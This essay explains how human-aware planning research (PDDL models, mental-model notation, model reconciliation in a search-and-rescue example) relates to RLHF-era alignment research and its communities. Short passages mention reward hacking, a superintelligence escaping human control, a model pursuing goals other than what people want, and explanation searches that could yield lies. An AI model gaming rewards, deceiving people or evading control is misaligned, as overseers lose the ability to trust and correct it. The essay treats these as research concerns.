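# How human-aware planning research relates to deep learning alignment

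## Planners, learned policies and the models people hold of them

Human-aware planning and deep learning alignment are areas of AI research that share the aim of building machines that act as people want and expect. Human-aware planning is part of automated planning, in which a program works out a course of action from an explicit description of the world. Researchers in human-aware planning add what a person wants, can do and believes about the machine to that description. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their users or developers intend. Most alignment research now deals with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a hand-written description.

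Planning researchers have precisely defined things that alignment researchers also care about, such as when behaviour will surprise an observer and what an explanation has to contain. Those definitions refer to the facts, goal and costs in a planning model. These can't be read directly from a trained network, so it is unclear how far the definitions apply to one.

### Classical planning

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, given an explicit model of what each action needs and does. It assumes that the world changes in discrete steps, that every action has exactly one outcome and that nothing relevant is hidden. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give such a model five parts:

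M = ⟨facts, actions, start, goal, costs⟩

Each fact is either true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The start is a state, and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, when any other fact may be true or false. Every action *a* has a positive cost, a set of preconditions pre(*a*) that must be true before it can run, a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false. It can run in a state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

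Take a robot at the entrance of a damaged building that has to reach a particular room. Three routes lead there. Rubble blocks route A. Route B is open. On route C a wall has collapsed and left a short cut, but the door at the far end is locked and the robot cannot open it. Five facts are enough to describe this: at-entrance, at-room, clear-A, gap-C and unlocked-C. At the start only at-entrance and gap-C are true, and the goal is at-room. The robot has five actions, and each of the four that take it to the room needs at-entrance:

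- take-A also needs clear-A and costs 4.
- clear-rubble needs at-entrance, makes clear-A true and costs 6.
- take-B needs nothing more and costs 7.
- take-C-long also needs unlocked-C and costs 12.
- take-C-short also needs both unlocked-C and gap-C, and costs 5.

A plan is valid if its actions can run in order and the last state satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less. Here the robot can clear the rubble and take route A at a cost of 6 + 4 = 10, or take route B at a cost of 7. Neither action for route C can run, because unlocked-C is false and no action makes it true, so the optimal plan is take-B.

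Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) sets out, PDDL divides the description in two. A domain definition holds the actions, and a problem definition holds the objects, the starting state and the goal, so one domain can serve for many buildings. The first action above would look like this:

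```
(:action take-A
  :precondition (and (at-entrance) (clear-A))
  :effect (and (at-room) (not (at-entrance))
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))
```

The domain model is the whole explicit description of states, actions, preconditions, effects and costs. A person who has never seen the robot can read the model to find out why the robot will not walk straight down route A. They can also add clear-A to the starting state, run the planner again and see the optimal plan change from take-B to take-A.

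### Markov decision processes and learned policies

Real rubble does not always give way at the first attempt. A Markov decision process, or MDP, allows an action to have several possible outcomes, each with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. In place of a goal and costs it has a reward, a number that the agent receives for taking an action in a state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time *t* as

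G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which favours the quicker route. Classical planning is the special case in which every outcome is certain, the reward for an action is minus its cost, and the process stops at the goal, with no discounting.

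Uncertain outcomes also change the form of the solution, because the right second action may depend on whether the first one worked. Instead of a fixed sequence of actions, the agent needs a policy, a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Suppose each attempt to clear the rubble cost 6 and succeeded half the time. A policy for route A would be to keep clearing until clear-A is true and then go. It would need two attempts on average, so its expected total cost would be 2 × 6 + 4 = 16.

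Dynamic programming can compute the optimal policy directly if the probabilities and rewards are known and there are few enough states to list. Murphy notes that these conditions usually don't hold, so an agent has to learn a good policy from experience, through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, after much trial and error, settles on a policy like "on below 70, off otherwise".

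That policy can be written on one line. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and the rule is spread over the network's weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. A language model acting as an agent is a learned policy in this sense. Its state is the text so far, including any tool output, and its action is the next stretch of text.

A network of this kind turns a state into an action and has little else that a person can inspect. It has no list of preconditions and no separate entry for the goal that someone could check or correct. An engineer can vary the input and observe the output, or train the network further, but normally can't edit a single weight that means "route A is clear". Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a vocabulary problem. Systems trained on data develop internal representations that may not translate into terms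 a person uses, so even an accurate account of the computation could fail to help its reader understand it.

Some systems combine planning and learning. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) applies learning to classical planning: it trains value functions, which score the available actions, on planning domains with explicit preconditions and effects. The domain model is readable, but the learned policy is not. Some reinforcement learning systems also plan ahead with a model of the world. Murphy's examples include MuZero, a game-playing program that searches through a model it has learned. But that model is also a network, and nobody can look up a precondition in it. The ideas that come from planning depend on a person being able to read and edit the model, so having a model is not enough.

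### RLHF and what researchers mean by alignment

For most of what people ask of a language model, nobody can write down the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people's judgements instead. Lambert describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model on roughly 10,000 worked examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to requests and does not merely continue the text. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher; OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this. In the last step the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

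E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where r is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The second term measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model as it was before this step, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that optimises a proxy too hard ends up with high scores and poor answers.

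In this much reduced MDP, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer gets a single score, however long it is. Developers also no longer rely on RLHF alone after the initial training on text. Lambert treats it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

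RLHF is a technique that people usually apply with the aim of alignment, which is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, under which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much research therefore uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The difficulty of identifying a system's goals hardly arises for a classical planner, because its goal is written explicitly in a file.

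Researchers also differ over what kind of system they want to align. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two conceptions of alignment. On the first, an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, and the paper includes fine-tuning language models towards desired behaviour here. The second is meant for artificial general intelligence and concerns whether many narrow abilities work together to serve a goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a problem for both: misalignment cannot be inferred from outcomes alone. An aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none, so an assessor has to specify the intention in advance rather than reconstruct it from the result.

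That is sound advice, but a person can intend more than one thing at once. Someone who sends the robot to the room intends it to get there efficiently, and may also have a particular route in mind. If the robot takes another route, it has behaved as intended if the target is the goal, but not if the target is the behaviour the person pictured. The two targets differ when the person is mistaken about the building. The definitions of alignment above do not distinguish between them, but human-aware planning has a notation that does.

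### The set of mental models

In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that teamwork between people and robots depends mostly on cognitive rather than physical coordination, and that a robot should therefore use a model of the human's mental state when making decisions. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2020), his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Kambhampati described the models involved. In the notation below, the superscript marks whom the model is about, and the subscript, if present, marks who holds it.

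- M^R is the robot's own model, the one it plans with.
- M^H is the human's model of their own goals and abilities.
- M^H_r is the robot's estimate of M^H.
- M^R_h is the human's model of the robot: what the person believes about its abilities, situation and goals.

The robot cannot observe people's beliefs directly, so it also has only an estimate of M^R_h. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, use the same symbol for the belief and the estimate because the robot has access only to the estimate. They define a human-aware planning problem as the triple ⟨M^R, M^H_r, M^R_h⟩, whereas a classical problem has only M^R. Earlier work on human-robot teams already used M^H_r to keep the robot out of people's way or to help them. M^R_h was new, and most of the ideas from this research depend on it.

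Sreedharan and colleagues call M^R an executable model, since the robot is meant to be able to carry out the plans that follow from it. M^R_h is a model of expectation, and a plan that looks good in it may be impossible to carry out. M^R can also contain errors, because the robot's sensors and maps can be wrong, so comparing the two models means comparing two fallible descriptions of the robot's situation.

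How much each model matters depends on the person's role. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) treat M^R_h as the most important model when the person supervises the machine, since useful feedback requires some idea of what information the machine has. For an end user, M^H matters most because the machine is there to serve that person's goals, and for a teammate both matter. They also distinguish what a person knows from how well the person reasons with it and from the vocabulary in which the person thinks about the task. Of the 46 papers they reviewed, published between 2020 and 2023, the great majority modelled knowledge. Only a few dealt with reasoning, and even fewer with vocabulary, where trained networks cause the most trouble.

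Obtaining M^R_h is itself a problem. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that records of how people behave are evidence about M^H and generally do not reveal M^R_h, unless people assume that the robot is just like them. If the robot and the person start from a shared map, the robot can use that as its first estimate. Otherwise it may have to consider several candidates. With *k* facts that the person may or may not believe, there are 2^k possible versions of M^R_h.

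None of this strictly requires a planner. Tulli and colleagues use "model" broadly enough to include a system that reacts by reflex, without planning, so the notation can extend to a learned policy. M^R_h also exists in such cases, since anyone who gives a language model a task has some belief, right or wrong, about what it can see and do. But a learned policy has no readable M^R to compare with that belief. RLHF does not supply one. Its reward model learns which answers people prefer, but does not separately represent what those people believed about the system when they chose.

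### The robot and its commander

Search and rescue is the standard illustration in this literature. Kambhampati and Chakraborti and colleagues both describe a robot inside a damaged building and a human commander outside, whose map dates from before the disaster. The building with three routes becomes such a case once it has a commander. On the commander's map route A is clear, the door on route C is unlocked, and the wall on route C still stands. The commander knows the robot's actions and their costs, and wants it to reach the same room. M^R and M^R_h then differ only in the starting state:

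- In M^R, the facts at-entrance and gap-C are true.
- In M^R_h, the facts at-entrance, clear-A and unlocked-C are true.

Models can also differ in other ways, for instance if the robot has lost an ability or its goal has changed. Limiting the differences to the map keeps the arithmetic simple, and Chakraborti and colleagues do the same in their rescue example. They define a plan's cost relative to a model, and set it to infinity if the plan does not work in that model.

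| Route | Cost in the commander's model, M^R_h | Cost in the robot's model, M^R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10, including 6 for clearing the rubble |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 12 | infinite: the door is locked (5 if it were open) |

The best plan in the commander's model is route A, at a cost of 4, while the best plan in the robot's model is route B, at a cost of 7. A commander who sees the robot set off along B will conclude that it is wasting 3 units, which is correct given the commander's map. They disagree about what the robot should do even though their models have the same goal and the same cost for every action. The robot can clear the rubble and take the route the commander expects, or it can take B and correct the commander's map.

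## How the two communities formed and how far apart they are

Human-aware planning researchers publish mostly at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, and at the annual conference of AAAI, whose former presidents include Kambhampati. Alignment researchers publish mostly at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or through the companies that build deep learning models. Both groups took shape between about 2014 and 2018, but the division between planning and neural network research is much older.

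### Symbolic and neural AI

When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, he and the other founders of the field saw thinking as computation with symbols that each stand for something. A planner that reasons with facts such as clear-A works this way. Connectionists, who build neural networks, hold that intelligent behaviour emerges from very many simple operations running in parallel, none of which means much by itself. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) tell the history of AI as a conflict between these two approaches. Symbolic researchers mocked and excluded the connectionists for a long time, then lost the leading position to them.

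Cardon and colleagues support this account with citation data. In February 2018 they collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from the Web of Science, a citation database, and linked the 100 most cited authors by how often publications cited them together. A clustering algorithm split the network in two. Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton, who developed deep learning, are at the centre of one cluster, together with statisticians and machine learning researchers such as Breiman and Vapnik. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon are in the other. Cardon and colleagues also compared the academic influence of 106,278 connectionist and 65,522 symbolic publications over time. Symbolic work dominated from the early 1960s, and connectionist work moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s.

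These data have two limits. First, two authors can appear together in many bibliographies because they disagree. The symbolic cluster includes Dreyfus, Searle and Brooks, three of the best-known critics of symbolic AI. Second, planning is on the symbolic side partly because the search terms for symbolic work include "planning" in combination with "logic". But planning's symbolic ancestry is also clear from its history, since Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, is a direct forerunner of today's planners.

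Many researchers first noticed the reversal in October 2012, at a competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled that the best established systems got about 27% wrong, while a neural network from Hinton's group got 17% wrong. The same researcher said that few people in the room worked on formal logic, but that they did believe a system's designer should be able to explain why each part of it was there. The neural network was a black box and did not meet this expectation, whereas a domain model meets it almost by definition. Researchers in explainable planning later treated this as an advantage of domain models.

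### Human-aware and explainable planning

In July 2016 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in New York with human-aware AI as its special theme. Kambhampati, who chaired the programme, later recalled that the tagline was "Why intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it?" It was a jab at the public debate about dangerous AI, and it also expressed the view that researchers could avoid such a future by building systems that pay attention to people from the start.

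Kambhampati developed this position in his 2018 presidential address, printed in 2020. He argued that AI's most celebrated achievements had taken place either far from people, like the Mars rovers, or in competition with them, like the programs that beat champions at chess, Go and poker. Researchers had been reluctant to include people in their systems because it looked like cheating to have a person do the intelligent part of the work. People in early systems had to be "AI-aware" because they were there to make up for what the program could not do. Kambhampati wanted AI to be aware of people instead. He dismissed much of the talk about doomsday as hand-wringing by pundits, but told his colleagues that they were responsible for designing agents that can get along with people. AAAI added a special track on human-aware AI in 2018.

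In 2017, Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London set the agenda for explainable planning with their paper *Explainable Planning*. They listed questions a user might ask a planner, such as why it chose an action, why it did not do what the user would have done, and why it now has to replan. They argued that planners are well placed to answer because their models are explicit. For example, if the commander from the previous section asks why the robot did not take route A, the planner can require route A, plan again and report that the new plan costs 10 instead of 7. In the same year, Kambhampati's group proposed model reconciliation, which starts from what the commander wrongly believes about the building.

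ICAPS began holding a regular workshop on this research in 2018, called Explainable AI Planning (XAIP). The organisers later renamed it Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP). *HAXP* (2026) took place in Dublin on 28 June, with two invited talks and nine papers. Most of the papers were close to the workshop's original focus, with topics such as how to explain a symbolic policy or how hard it is to lie in model reconciliation. Two were about language models, one on whether they explain plans well and the other on improving their ability to detect what a user wants but has not said. In the call for papers, the organisers also invited work on safety and on specifying rewards and preferences for reinforcement learning agents. An alignment researcher would recognise these topics, although the call does not use the word "alignment".

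### From *Superintelligence* to the AI laboratories

Alignment research began with a different worry, that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic if its goal didn't match what they want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a system told to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control.

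In the summer of 2016 this philosophical concern turned into a technical programme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. It named five problems that researchers could study on existing systems:

- negative side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted
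- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking its work is expensive
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Roytburg and Miller connect several of these with the earlier scenarios. For example, they connect side effects with the paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. In August Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founding investigators included at least one researcher with a background in classical planning, Bart Selman of Cornell University, who helped show in the 1990s that logic solvers can find plans.

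A year later Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People picked the better of two short clips of an agent, and the agent trained on a reward learned from those choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. RLHF for language models developed from this method.

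By then AI companies were doing much of the alignment research. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI applied RLHF to its commercial models in 2022. Alignment became part of product development, while human-aware planning remained largely a university subject, tested on small search-and-rescue or household problems.

| Year | Human-aware and explainable planning | Alignment |
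|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | IJCAI adopts human-aware AI as its theme (July) | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June); the Berkeley centre opens (August) |
| 2017 | Fox, Long and Magazzeni publish their agenda; Kambhampati's group proposes model reconciliation | OpenAI and DeepMind train agents from human preferences |
| 2018 | First XAIP workshop; AAAI's human-aware track; Kambhampati's address | |
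| 2020 | First workshop on planning and reinforcement learning | |
| 2021–22 | | Anthropic starts; OpenAI releases InstructGPT |
| 2025 | | AAAI holds a special track on alignment |
| 2026 | HAXP meets in Dublin | AAAI's alignment track prints 106 papers |

The three events of 2016 happened within about ten weeks and responded to the same public anxiety about AI, but they led to different research. At IJCAI, the remedy was a machine with a better model of the person. *Concrete Problems* discussed ways to keep a learning system from exploiting a flawed objective.

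### What the organisers of a joint workshop report

Planning and learning researchers meet most often at ICAPS's *Workshop on Bridging the Gap Between AI Planning and (Reinforcement) Learning (PRL)*. Its organisers wrote in the 2026 call that the two communities work on similar problems but "remain somewhat unaware of each other". ICAPS used almost the same sentence to announce the first edition, held online in October 2020.

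The complaint has probably stayed the same for six years because nobody has rewritten the opening of the call, not because nothing has changed. The rest of the evidence points to regular contact. The 2026 workshop was the tenth in the series. Two of the five invited speakers at the first workshop came from DeepMind, including Julian Schrittwieser, who presented the game-playing program MuZero. The 19 accepted papers included PDDLGym, a tool that turns planning problems written in PDDL into practice environments for reinforcement learning.

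The sentence is about reinforcement learning, not alignment. The organisers' topics in both years concern how to make plans or policies, for instance by learning search heuristics or action models. None concerns human feedback or what a person expects of the system. A planning researcher could attend all ten workshops and learn a lot about deep reinforcement learning without hearing about RLHF. ICAPS's *Workshop Program Overview* (2026) lists twelve workshops, including one on language models and one on reliability, but no title mentions alignment.

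### A count of who writes with whom

Researchers can measure a gap like this by mapping who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller did so for a different pair of communities, AI safety (in which they include alignment) and AI ethics (which covers fairness, accountability and harm that AI already does). They started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

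Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labeled each author by applying the same rule to all of that author's papers together. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. They report that 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same community, a measure called homophily. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

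It is odd for the overall figure to be higher than both of its parts. The numbers do fit together if the overall figure leaves out every link to a mixed author. For each link between a safety author and an ethics author, there are then 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 links within ethics, which gives

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The same calculation reproduces the overall figure of 71.2% for the network of papers. But 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, so the 83.1% seems to describe only people who have kept entirely to one side. The more active half of the field looks much less divided than that figure suggests. However, a single ethics keyword in one safety paper is enough to classify an author as mixed. Pure authors do prefer their own side, since only about half of their links would have stayed within one community if they had chosen collaborators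 at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the connections between the communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The figure was still 52.9% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network and would appear between almost any two groups in it. Their distance test gives stronger evidence of separation, since a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

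None of this measures the distance between planning and alignment. The twelve conferences include AAAI but not ICAPS, and because "explainability" and "interpretability" are safety keywords, an explainable planning paper from AAAI that got through the filter would probably have counted as safety. A similar study of planning and alignment would need to add ICAPS and a list of planning keywords. Even then, co-authorship would answer only part of the question. Roytburg and Miller point out that it records active collaboration but misses influence through reading, and a researcher can adopt a definition from people they have never worked with.

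### What AAAI's alignment track prints

AAAI has published planning research for decades, so its special track on alignment is a good place to look for it. The track's organisers accept papers on value alignment, oversight, interpretability and evaluation, among other topics. If ideas from human-aware planning had become a normal part of alignment research, some of the track's papers should use them.

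None of the 106 paper titles in the track at AAAI's January 2026 conference in Singapore contains "plan", "planner", "planning" or "PDDL", while about half contain "language model" or "LLM". The titles are from the contents printed by AAAI (2026), which match the listing in the computer science bibliography dblp, *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). The previous year's track was smaller, with 66 papers listed in AAAI (2025), and none of their titles contains any of the four planning terms either.

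The closest title in 2026 is probably *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, by Steven Jones, Robert Wray and John Laird. Laird co-created Soar, a symbolic architecture for intelligent agents that dates from the early 1980s. So symbolic AI has some presence in the track, though no title indicates work on planning models.

A title search can miss papers that use a planning model without naming it there, and papers that planning researchers write on other subjects. For example, Shlomo Zilberstein, who has worked on planning under uncertainty for decades, co-wrote a 2025 alignment-track paper on using a language model to help learn people's preferences. The submission rules also affect the count. In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) told authors that papers could not move between the main programme and the alignment track. Somebody with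 a new method for explaining plans therefore has to choose between them, and the main programme has reviewers who know planning. The count of zero is good evidence about where planning researchers send their work, but weaker evidence about what alignment researchers have read.

AAAI treats planning and learning as separate communities. The preface to its 2025 proceedings describes a "Bridge Program" for bringing distinct fields together and gives planning and learning as the example (AAAI, 2025).

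### People who have worked on both sides

Anca Dragan has moved furthest between the two fields. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she recalls that her doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University was about robots that infer a person's goal by watching them. The terms "legibility" and "predictability" in human-aware planning also come from her early papers on robot motion. She then started a lab at Berkeley and turned to alignment in 2015, soon after *Superintelligence* came out. She began to worry in March 2016, when she watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Winning at Go is easy to define, but she could not see how to define success for a robot in a house or a car on a road.

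Dragan faced the second problem at the self-driving car company Waymo, where she worked one day a week for six years. Crossing a double line is illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do, so a car needs some rule for when it may cross one. Her group stopped writing objectives by hand and learned them from people instead. Dragan later joined Google DeepMind, where she took charge of AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, a former student from her laboratory, runs the company's work on the safety of more advanced systems.

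Her concerns changed along the way. At Berkeley she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it did not know that anyone cared about it. She points out that a language model does know this. She now worries that a system will understand what people want and still pursue something else, because training gave it a different target. In planning, the earlier worry corresponds naturally to a condition missing from the stated goal. The later worry is harder to match, because a classical planner has no separate information about what people want that could conflict with its goal.

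Dylan Hadfield-Menell also began with planning for robots and published on combined task and motion planning, in which a robot chooses both its actions and the movements to carry them out. As Dragan's student, he then worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns its objective from a person while helping them. He is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has been involved in AAAI's alignment track more consistently than anyone else. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* for 2025 lists his co-chairs as Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

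Sanneman comes from research on human-robot teams. She wrote her doctoral thesis at MIT under Julie Shah, one of the two programme chairs of AAAI's 2025 conference. In it, she studied how a robot can explain its reward function so that people can tell whether its objective matches what they want. Her work is close to that of XAIP researchers, who explain plans rather than objectives.

The 2026 organisers were Hadfield-Menell, Sanneman and Sarath Sreedharan. Sreedharan took his doctorate with Kambhampati, wrote much of the research on mental models described in the previous section, and co-authored three of the nine papers at the 2026 HAXP workshop. Since one of the central figures in human-aware planning helped to run the alignment track, the absence of planning from its titles is hard to attribute to ignorance among the organisers.

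Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto has carried ideas between the two communities while continuing to work on planning and knowledge representation. She co-chaired the programme of the 2018 AAAI conference with Kilian Weinberger, a machine learning researcher. That year she and her students presented reward machines at ICML. A reward machine represents a reinforcement learning agent's reward as a small automaton, which a person can read and the agent can use to learn faster. Her group later formulated the side-effects problem from *Concrete Problems* for classical planners.

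AAAI's chairs have changed again for the conference in Montréal in February 2027. AAAI (2026) names Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, also of MIT, but neither Sanneman nor Sreedharan. The list of topics now also includes AI systems that do AI research, prompt injection and the behaviour of many agents together. It still does not mention planning, but a new entry covers how interactions between people and AI systems shape alignment, and how to design those interactions to support human intentions and oversight. A paper on mental models would fit this entry better than any heading in the two earlier calls.

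## Explaining a plan by correcting the listener's beliefs

Suppose a commander objects to a robot's choice of route B because the commander's map is out of date. The robot can resolve the objection by correcting the map, but not by describing how it searched for the route. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Yu Zhang and Subbarao Kambhampati formalized this idea as model reconciliation. Until then, researchers had mostly explained plans in terms of the planner's own model, which the four called a soliloquy. Such an explanation can help a developer who knows the model, but not a listener who has different beliefs about the robot.

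### When an explanation is complete

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out the method in full. It starts from the robot's plan π, the robot's own model M^R and its estimate of the person's model, M^R_h. An explanation is a set of changes E to the person's model that satisfies three conditions:

1. M̂^R_h = M^R_h + E
2. C(π, M^R) = C*(M^R)
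3. C(π, M̂^R_h) = C*(M̂^R_h)

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in model M, C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model, and the hat marks the person's model after the update. The second condition requires the plan to be optimal for the robot. The third requires it to be optimal in the person's updated model too, so that the person no longer sees a better one. An explanation that meets the third condition is called complete.

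Sreedharan and colleagues define a single change by rewriting each model as a list of statements, with one for every fact in the starting state and the goal, and one for every precondition, effect and cost of an action. A change adds or removes one statement, and it must bring the person's model closer to M^R. Without that restriction, the same search would produce lies, such as a claim that an open corridor is blocked.

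A complete explanation always exists because the robot can tell the person every difference between the person's model and M^R. The person's model then becomes identical to M^R, where the plan is optimal by the second condition.

These conditions apply when a person asks "Why this plan?", which implicitly compares the plan with every alternative. A person may also ask about one alternative, called a foil. The changes to the person's beliefs then only have to give the robot's plan a lower cost than the foil. If the commander asks why the robot did not take route C, the robot has nothing to correct, because C has a cost of 12 and B a cost of 7 on the commander's own map.

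### How much to tell the commander

The commander's map differs from the robot's on three facts: route A is blocked, the door on route C is locked, and a collapsed wall has made route C shorter. The robot can mention any combination of these, which gives eight possible updated models.

| What the robot tells the commander | Cheapest plan in the updated model | Is route B optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, at 4 | No |
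| A is blocked | B, at 7 | Yes |
| C is locked | A, at 4 | No |
| C is shorter | A, at 4 | No |
| A is blocked, C is locked | B, at 7 | Yes |
| A is blocked, C is shorter | C, at 5 | No |
| C is locked, C is shorter | A, at 4 | No |
| All three | B, at 7 | Yes |

Sreedharan and colleagues define several types of explanation, which differ in how much they reveal:

- A model patch explanation gives every difference. Here it makes three changes.
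- A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. Here it is empty, because both models agree about take-B, and the commander would still prefer A.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete set of changes. Here it is the single statement that A is blocked.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that stays complete whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. Here it makes two changes: A is blocked and C is locked.

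The last two differ because of the shortcut. A commander who knows only that A is blocked accepts route B. If the commander then hears that C has become shorter, C appears to take 5 units, and the robot seems to be wasting 2 units by taking B. Telling the commander in advance that C is locked prevents this.

The shorter explanation also leaves the commander with a false belief about the door. This does no harm while only the robot's route matters, but it could if the commander sent a second team along C. Sreedharan and colleagues defend such omissions by comparing them with teaching, in which pupils learn Newton's physics before Einstein's. They add that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and have to make sure that later details do not contradict their first explanation.

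The user's model can also differ from the robot's on what an action requires or does, rather than on a map. In another example from the same paper, a real robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who does not know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The monotonic explanation is instead that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation is therefore not always part of the monotonic one, although it never contains more changes.

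There can also be several smallest explanations, all equally good by the definition. But in an earlier study by the same group, participants tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

### Searching through models

Model reconciliation searches through models, whereas an ordinary planner searches through states of the world. For each model it considers, model reconciliation has to solve a planning problem to find out whether the robot's plan is optimal in that model.

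The algorithm finds a minimally complete explanation by starting at M^R_h and trying smaller sets of changes before larger ones. Among sets of the same size, it first tries changes that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person currently expects. The commander expects take-A, which needs clear-A, so the algorithm first tries removing clear-A. Route B is optimal in the resulting model, so the search ends after one step.

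The search for a monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting at M^R and looking for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely withhold. It can withhold the short cut, since B remains optimal without it. It cannot withhold the locked door, because C would then seem to cost 5. It also cannot withhold the blocked route, because A would then seem to cost 4. Any larger set that includes either of these differences also fails, so the algorithm skips it. The algorithm checks four of the eight models and concludes that the robot must mention the blocked route and the locked door.

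Real problems have more differences, and each one doubles the number of models. Sreedharan and colleagues measured the effect on four problems in Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot stacks blocks. The search for a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten, depending on the problem.

How much shorter an explanation can be than a full list of differences depends on the domain. In four problems about planetary rovers, one or two changes out of ten were enough. Finding these explanations took less than two minutes, but finding monotonic ones took more than half an hour. In four delivery problems, a complete explanation needed four or five of the five differences, so it was little or no shorter than the full list.

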